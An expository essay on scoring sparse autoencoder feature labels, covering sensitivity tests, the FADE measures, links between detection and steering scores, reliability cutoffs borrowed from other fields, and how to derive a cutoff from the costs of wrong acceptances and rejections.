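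In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps directly. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They measured this for features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

Most features did well, but some with high label scores did not. Of the 1,347 features with a detection score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) responded to at most a fifth. Across all 2,061 features in the sample, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

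Some of the 82 could be due to chance, since a feature that responds to 70% of suitable texts will respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. It will respond to two or fewer less than 0.2% of the time, so the 23 are much harder to explain by chance.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating passages and unrelated texts, without saying which were which. The annotators rated all the unrelated texts as unrelated or only weakly related. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

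Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training can make the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active, because this reduces the number of active features. The label "mathematics" then describes the passages that activate the first feature well, but it is too broad because it also covers algebra passages that don't activate it.

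The figures apply only to fairly common and simple features. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled, leaving out any that had too few examples in two million tokens or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, although earlier work had found that wider SAEs get better label scores. Choosing an SAE by its label scores could therefore favor one with less sensitive features.

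### A bad label or a bad feature

Tian and colleagues wrote their texts from examples, not from the label, so their results are about the feature. In preliminary tests, adding the label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A low score on texts written from a label could therefore result from a problem with the label or with the feature.

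*FADE* tries to tell them apart with four measures, one of which is the purity score described earlier. For clarity, a language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare how strongly the feature responds to these and to random passages:

clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random passage does. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural passages, comparing those that a rater says contain the concept with those that do not. For faithfulness, the researchers turn the feature up or down while the model writes, and measure how often the concept appears:

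faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of texts that contain the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any setting. If R_max is below R₀, faithfulness is 0. If the concept appears in 5% of texts with the feature off and in 24% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.19/0.95, or 0.20.

Puri and colleagues use the pattern of scores to diagnose what has gone wrong.

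| Example | Low scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "under someone's belt", labeled "belt" | Clarity | Label close but not specific enough |
| Label describes the feature's main meaning | Purity | Feature has several meanings |
| Label covers far more than the feature responds to | Responsiveness and purity | Label too broad |
| Active on "each" and many unrelated words | Clarity and purity | Feature has no single clear meaning |

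A single score can hide these differences. Puri and colleagues examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from a project that had trained its explainer to get high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

Keeping the SAE the same and changing the labels gives more direct evidence of bad labels. For an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, new labels raised average clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69, compared with the labels on Neuronpedia. At least part of the earlier low scores must have come from the labels. (Puri and colleagues had used *FADE* to refine the prompt for the new labels, so some improvement on its measures was to be expected.)

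The table's diagnoses are less certain than they appear. A feature with low sensitivity would also have low clarity, even with a perfect label, because many of the texts written from the label would not activate it. Its responsiveness and purity could stay high, since the natural passages come mostly from those that activate the feature. Its scores would then look just like those in the "belt" example. Tian and colleagues' method could show whether the label or the feature is the problem. If texts written from the examples activate the feature but texts written from the label do not, the problem is the label. If neither kind does, the problem is probably the feature.

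The measures also depend on the rater. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o judged free of the concept, 79% of those it judged to show the concept clearly, and 45% of those it placed in between. Dropping the in-between passages helps, but it would not remove errors that both models share.

### Label scores and steering

Faithfulness is the only label score that depends on what a feature does to the model's output. In *FADE*, the labels with the highest faithfulness (0.29) came from a method that uses only the words a feature makes more likely. These labels also had the lowest clarity (0.38). The best description of what activates a feature can therefore differ from the best description of its effects.

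This matters for steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better detection scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model rated the steered texts on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score combines the three ratings on a scale from 0 to 2.

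The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between detection and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the SAE with the better detection score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was −0.22 among those with about 520, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so this negative value could easily be due to chance.

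Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next word. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between an SAE's detection score and its improvement in steering score was −0.069, with an interval that included zero. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best.

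That conclusion goes too far, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40. The second steers better before and after selection, but it improves by 100% while the first improves by 200%. Detection scores could therefore predict how well the selected features steer without predicting the percentage gain. Correlating detection scores with the steering scores after selection would test the claim directly.

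All these correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether a feature with a high label score steers better than a low-scoring feature in the same SAE. Someone choosing a feature from its label would need to know this.

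## Whether any cutoff can be justified for feature labels

Anyone who uses feature labels has to decide which to rely on, and researchers often use a cutoff. Some compare a reliability coefficient with a cutoff used in psychology or medicine. Others count a feature as interpretable if its own score is high enough.

### Reliability cutoffs borrowed from other fields

The Stability Check by van der Ben and colleagues requires an ICC of at least 0.5. It also requires that, when researchers repeat the scoring, the lists of top-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as random lists would.

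Whether a score meets the ICC requirement depends heavily on what the researcher varies. All eight ICCs (four kinds of score on two models) were below 0.5 with new draws of passages, which is the default, but six of the eight were above 0.5 with reworded labels. A researcher who only reworded the labels could therefore truthfully report that most of the scores met the requirement.

The overlap cutoff is easy to reach when the lists are short. Van der Ben and colleagues divide the number of features in both lists by the number in either list, and compare this with the value for random lists:

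chance overlap = k / (2N − k)

For lists of k = 10 from N = 250 features, chance overlap is 10/490, or 0.020. Two lists that share one feature overlap by 1/19, or 0.053, which is 2.6 times chance. Two random lists share at least one feature about a third of the time, so a comparison of just two explainers could easily meet the overlap requirement by luck. With new draws, detection on Pythia met that requirement at 2.09 times chance, although its ICC was only 0.178.

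Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing the cutoff as a minimum condition, "not a guarantee of validity". They add that a lower ICC can be acceptable for some applications, and suggest using the ICCs in other studies as a guide. Using other studies this way treats common values as acceptable, which is the weakness Ellis saw in using average reliabilities as a standard.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used Landis and Koch's bands. Their program finds the tokens most closely tied to a feature in the model's weights. It labels the feature "semantic" if those tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few of them. To check the program, they had Llama 3 70B judge 1,000 semantic and 1,000 other features in each of several layers. Kappa averaged 0.83, which they describe as "substantial-to-near-perfect".

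This kappa applies to samples in which half the features were semantic, where it corresponds to 91.5% agreement. In Gemma 2 2B, the program classified an average of 24% of features as semantic. If the judge agreed with the program on 91.5% of each kind of feature, kappa for a random sample would be 0.78. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, one version of the test found almost no semantic features. If 2% were semantic, the same agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.28, which is rated only "fair".

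In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. Two authors independently rated the third description for 40 features. They agreed on whether it was good enough in 37 of the 40 cases, with a kappa of 0.826. Bland's formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 1, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.77. A study of this size can't show whether agreement is above 0.80, or even above Krippendorff's lower cutoff of 0.667.

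The two raters also sorted the connections into three types and agreed on 70%, with a kappa of 0.576. Liu and colleagues call this agreement "substantial", but on Landis and Koch's scale it is "moderate". They don't cite the scale and may have meant the word in its everyday sense, but a reader who knows the scale would take it to mean higher agreement than the raters reached.

### Score cutoffs and the reasons for them

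Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, justify their cutoff unusually clearly. They used the intruder task, which needs no label, to test features from an SAE for Boltz-1, a protein structure prediction model. They count a feature as interpretable if a language model finds the intruder in at least half the trials. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Each feature had at least 24 trials, and with 24, the chance of reaching 50% by guessing is less than 0.1%.

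Of the 141 features, 17 passed the cutoff. If Jedryszek and Crook had accepted every feature that beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level, 61 would have passed. The stricter cutoff makes sense when testing many features, since about seven of the 141 would pass a 5% test by chance even if the model guessed every time.

This reason supports the claim that the model did better than guessing on all 17 features, but it doesn't show that interpretability begins at 50%. A guesser would also be very unlikely to reach 43% accuracy over 42 trials, the median number in this study. Jedryszek and Crook say they fixed the cutoff in advance as a round number. They also tried cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6, and their main result, that a filter that takes little compute reduces the number of features to test, held at both.

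The reason for having a cutoff may not justify the particular number chosen. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared features that reappear when the SAE is retrained with features that do not. Part of the analysis kept only features with a detection score above 0.7, to reduce noise from poor labels. The paper used the detection test from *SAEBench*. The default version of that test gives 0.71 to a rater who calls every passage silent, as in the beekeeping example, so a label can pass the cutoff without helping the rater find a single active passage.

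Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, needed reliable labels to train a model that describes features. They had a language model rate existing labels from Neuronpedia. They used a label for training only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for specificity, its feature scored at least 4 out of 5 for consistency, and the label fit at least seven of eight examples. They explain why they filtered the labels but not why they chose these cutoffs.

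Liu and colleagues show how much a pass rate can depend on the cutoffs. To pass, a feature must activate on at least 80% of the texts that should activate it and stay inactive on at least 80% of similar texts that should not. The description of its effect on the output must score at least 0.5, and the description of the connection must be rated at least 4 out of 5. The table shows the share of 250 features that pass all the tests when one cutoff changes.

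| Cutoff that changes | Looser | Default | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation tests (0.7, 0.8, 0.9) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 49.6% |
| Effect on output (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 80.8% | 80.0% | 62.8% |
| Connection (3, 4, 5) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 16.4% |

Loosening a cutoff adds almost no features, while tightening one excludes many. One reason is that the agent revises each description until it passes, for up to ten rounds, so few features end up just below a cutoff and many end up just above it. This resembles the excess of published Cronbach's alpha values at .70.

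The activation results also seem to come in steps of 0.2, judging by the published averages. If so, a cutoff of 0.9 requires a perfect score, and a cutoff of 0.7 has the same effect as one of 0.8.

Liu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of cutoffs, and revision raised the pass rate in all of them, by 6 to 72 percentage points. This is good evidence for the main finding that revision improves the scores, but the figure of 80% means little without the cutoffs. The figure also depends on the judge, since a second language model disagreed with the first on about one in five decisions about whether the connection passed.

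Liu and Deng write that their measures are continuous "with no apparent cutoff". After inspecting features by hand, they set each measure's cutoff at its median in one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer pass each cutoff by construction. They used the same values in every other layer.

They then moved the cutoffs from the median to other percentiles between the 40th and 60th. The rank correlation between the new and old pass rates across layers was always at least 0.87. So their claims about which layers have more semantic features are fairly safe, but the number of semantic features depends on the choice of percentile.

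### Arbitrary, conventional and justified

Critics often use the word "arbitrary" for different kinds of cutoff. A cutoff is arbitrary if nobody can say why it is better than nearby values and people gain nothing by sharing it. It is conventional if other values would have worked as well but people benefit from using the same one, as with driving on the right. It is justified if someone can derive it from the purpose of the decision and the harm that mistakes would do.

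By these definitions, the ICC cutoff of 0.5 in the Stability Check is a proposed convention that will be useful only if other researchers adopt it. Jedryszek and Crook's cutoff of 0.5 is justified for ruling out guessing but arbitrary as a definition of interpretability. Liu and Deng's choice of the median is arbitrary, but this is harmless for conclusions that stay the same when the percentile changes.

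### The argument against borrowing

The case against using cutoffs from other fields for feature labels can be put in four steps:

1. The familiar cutoffs were conventions or rules of thumb for particular uses.
2. The value of a coefficient depends on the items and the raters, so the same value can mean different things in different studies.
3. Label scoring differs from those earlier uses in both its items and its raters.
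4. Therefore, passing a borrowed cutoff does not show that a label, or a set of labels, is good enough.

The history supports the first step, but a number can be useful whatever its origin. The 5% significance level is also a convention. In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, Gwet writes that basing benchmarks on accumulated experience has "undeniable merits", and that long-time users of kappa find Landis and Koch's scale useful. He considers the choice of scale less important than how researchers apply it, but he rejects Fleiss's scale because its middle band, from .40 to .75, combines values that few people would accept with values that many would.

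Experience can justify a cutoff if people learn how the decisions they based on it turned out. A hospital that relies on two doctors' readings, for example, may eventually learn which patients were ill. Researchers who accept a feature label seldom find out whether it was wrong, so they have little experience yet that could justify a cutoff.

Shared cutoffs have other benefits that don't depend on experience. They make studies easier to compare, although most of this benefit comes from reporting the same coefficient under the same conditions, which doesn't require a cutoff. They also expose very poor data with little effort. With new draws, the highest of the eight ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues report was 0.349, so all eight fall below any cutoff commonly used for the ICC.

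The most important benefit of a shared cutoff is that researchers can't choose their own after seeing the results. This is a strong reason to fix a cutoff in advance, and a borrowed one is better than one chosen to fit the data. But a shared cutoff leaves other choices open, such as whether to vary the passages or the wording, and people may adjust a scale or a label until it just passes.

The second step follows from the mathematics of the coefficients. Researchers could make a shared cutoff for labels possible by standardising the test. If every study used the same mix of active and silent passages, the same rater and the same way of sampling features, a kappa of 0.70 would mean much the same in each. But the field would have to work out the right cutoff for that test, and nothing suggests that it would be 0.70 or 0.80.

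The third step is the easiest to dispute. A person who reads passages and decides whether each one is about beekeeping is doing ordinary content analysis. When two people rate labels, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, Krippendorff's cutoffs are about as relevant as they are for newspaper articles. His warning that the right cutoff depends on the purpose also applies.

The more important difference is that content analysts usually have no answer key, so they measure agreement because they can't measure accuracy. Someone who scores a label by detection knows which passages activate the feature and can count the rater's mistakes. Agreement between raters is still useful for finding ambiguous labels, but it isn't needed as a substitute for accuracy.

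An ICC of 0.5 is not a minimum condition for every use of feature labels. Averages over many features can be precise when single scores are not, and uniformly excellent labels would have a low ICC. This is a reply to defenders who say that the conclusion attacks a claim nobody makes, since van der Ben and colleagues describe their cutoffs only as a minimum condition.

Score cutoffs lead to mistakes in both directions too. Tian and colleagues show eight features with label scores above 0.9 that did not respond to any of the new texts written to activate them, though the way the texts began may explain this for three of the eight. They also sampled eight features with label scores of at most 0.6 that responded to at least 80% of the new texts, and found that they tended to be interpretable.

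The argument against treating a borrowed cutoff as proof of quality is sound, but it doesn't show that researchers should avoid shared cutoffs altogether. Even an imperfect cutoff can help them catch poor data and limit cherry-picking. To justify a particular value, researchers need to know how precise the scores are and how serious a mistake would be.

### A score of 0.72 and a cutoff of 0.70

Suppose a feature's label has a detection score of 0.72 and the cutoff is 0.70. Across features, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.178, the ICC for detection on Pythia with new draws. The standard error of measurement is:

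0.10 × √(1 − 0.178) = 0.091

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 0.18, so the score is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.54 to 0.90. (The scores in that experiment were less spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.056. The margin would then be 0.10, which is still five times the distance to the cutoff.)

The feature's long-run average is in fact more likely to be below 0.70 than above it. When scores are this unreliable, most high scores are partly luck, and a new draw will usually bring them closer to the mean. If the mean score is 0.67, the best estimate of the feature's long-run average is:

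0.67 + 0.178 × (0.72 − 0.67) = 0.68

If scores and errors are normally distributed, the chance that a feature's long-run average score exceeds 0.70 is about 29%. A feature would need to score about 0.84 on a single draw for that chance to reach 50%.

Two draws would put the same feature on the same side of the cutoff 58% of the time, compared with 53% if the scores were unrelated. This gives a kappa of 0.11.

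Averaging over 14 draws raises the reliability to 0.75 and cuts the margin to about 0.05. A feature with an average of 0.72 would then have a 64% chance of a long-run average above 0.70. Features this close to the cutoff are hard to classify even with good data, so it makes sense to report them as undecided, or to take further draws for them rather than for features with very high or very low scores.

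A single score from the *SAEBench* test is also too coarse for fine distinctions. With 14 passages, the possible scores near the cutoff are 0.64, 0.71 and 0.79. Moving the cutoff from 0.65 to 0.70 would not change which features pass, but moving it from 0.70 to 0.72 would exclude every feature with ten correct answers.

### Deriving a cutoff from the cost of mistakes

Where the cutoff should be depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong label compared with rejecting a right one, so more precise scores would not be enough to set it.

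Let p be the probability that a label is right. If a researcher accepts it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance. If the researcher rejects it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is the better choice when:

p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

If accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a right one, the researcher should accept any label that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong label is nine times as bad, the researcher should accept a label only if its probability of being right is more than 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

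This cutoff is for the probability that a label is right, which is not the same as its score. A detection score of 0.9 means that a rater classified 90% of the passages correctly, not that the label has a 90% chance of being right. To convert scores into probabilities, researchers need labels whose quality they have checked some other way. Suppose that experts checked labels at different score levels and found the following:

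| Detection score | Labels that were right (invented data) |
|---|---|
| 0.60–0.69 | 25% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 55% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 75% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 92% |

The same scores and labels justify three different cutoffs, depending on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the score cutoff should be 0.70. If false acceptances are nine times as bad, it should be 0.90. If false rejections are four times as bad, a label's probability of being correct only has to exceed 0.2, and even labels with a score of 0.60 are worth accepting.

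The relevant probability is the chance that a label near the cutoff is right, not the average for all labels above it. Labels above the cutoff might be right 90% of the time on average because most have nearly perfect scores, while those that just passed might be right only 60% of the time.

Nobody knows exactly how much worse one error is than the other, but a rough range is often enough. If people agree that a false acceptance is between five and twenty times as bad as a false rejection, the required probability is between 0.83 and 0.95. They can also debate the ratio by discussing what the labels are for, which is hard to do with a bare 0.70, so the method does more than replace an arbitrary cutoff with an arbitrary ratio.

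### Choosing features to inspect

When a researcher uses scores to decide which features to inspect, inspecting one with a wrong label does little harm. Suppose it wastes ten minutes, while missing a useful feature is as bad as losing 40 minutes of work. The researcher should then inspect any feature whose label has more than a 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, chance of being right.

Someone with a fixed amount of time can test the most promising features first and stop when the time runs out, without needing a cutoff. Jedryszek and Crook compared two ways of ranking their 141 protein features for this purpose, first by how reliably a feature reappeared when the SAE was retrained, and second by how consistently it was active on one amino acid. Someone with time to test 17 features would have found nine of the 17 that passed the intruder task by using the first ranking, and 12 by using the second.

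In their results, five of the passing features were linked to places where proteins do something specific, such as binding zinc. A strict filter requiring a reappearance score of at least 0.5 would have removed four of them. For a biologist looking for such features, these false rejections would matter far more than a few wasted inspections.

### Labels as safety evidence

A wrong label does more harm when it supports a claim about safety, such as the claim that a certain feature makes a model refuse harmful requests. People could then trust a safeguard that does not work, and they may not inspect the feature again.

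*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces how training data affects a model's refusals, using SAE features that a language model labeled. The researchers checked a random sample of 25 labels and scored each 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The average score was 0.766, and kappa was 0.648. With so few features, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to tell whether kappa meets a cutoff of .667 or .80.

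The average rating is more informative, although it mixes partly right labels with fully right ones. If we treat 0.766 as the probability that a typical label is right, relying on the label makes sense as long as a false acceptance is no more than 3.3 times (0.766/0.234) as bad as a false rejection. A probability of 0.766 may be high enough for exploratory research, but it is well below the 0.9 required when a false acceptance is nine times as bad.

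Safety arguments may also rely on several labels. If an argument needs five labels to be right, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 59%. To raise that chance to 90%, each label would need about a 98% chance of being right.

A strict cutoff can be riskier than a loose one. Suppose a team searches an SAE for features related to deception so that people can examine them. Rejecting a correct label could hide the feature the team most needs to see, while accepting a wrong one only gives people an extra feature to examine. The team might use a low cutoff for this search and a high one for the labels it cites as evidence.

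Whether a label is right also depends on how the feature will be used. A feature used as an alarm has to respond to nearly all relevant texts. If a feature has a detection score above 0.9 but doesn't respond to new texts, its label may describe the known examples perfectly but would be wrong for this purpose.

### What calibration would require

Researchers can derive a cutoff from the consequences of errors only if they have checked a sample of labels against something other than the label score. Jedryszek and Crook did this for proteins, using a database of known protein sites. They turned each label into a prediction, such as that a feature should be active more often at zinc-binding sites than on the same amino acids elsewhere. The prediction held for 11 of the 16 passing features with a testable claim of this kind.

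That is 69%, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 86%. This is probably enough to justify accepting these claims when both mistakes are equally bad, but clearly not when accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. All 17 labels were right about the amino acid, so a biologist who needed only that information could accept them all.

The sample has to include features below the cutoff, or nobody can estimate how many good labels the cutoff rejects. Jedryszek and Crook tested one such feature, which had an intruder accuracy of 0.42, and the database supported its zinc label. This shows that false rejections happen, but one example isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

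It also matters how many labels are right to begin with. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in 155. The existing label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

Suppose a score cutoff accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones. If 11.5% of all labels are right, the share of accepted labels that are right is:

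0.115 × 0.9 / (0.115 × 0.9 + 0.885 × 0.1) = 0.54

If half of all labels were right, the same cutoff would give 0.90. A cutoff that works for one SAE can therefore be far too lenient for another, even with the same rater and the same test. Researchers would need to check new labels whenever they change the SAE, the explainer or the scoring procedure.

A higher accuracy standard requires a larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that more than 90% of the labels near a cutoff are right, researchers need to check 29 labels and find no mistakes, or check 46 and find only one. The 25 labels in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* would have been too few to show this even if all of them had been right.

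Meng and colleagues checked 50 of the labels that passed their filter, which would be enough if no more than one was wrong. They report that the examples were "generally coherent" and matched the labels, but don't say how many labels were wrong. With that number, and a similar check of labels that failed the filter, they could have estimated how often the filter passes wrong labels and rejects correct ones, and whether 4 out of 5 was a sensible cutoff for their purpose.
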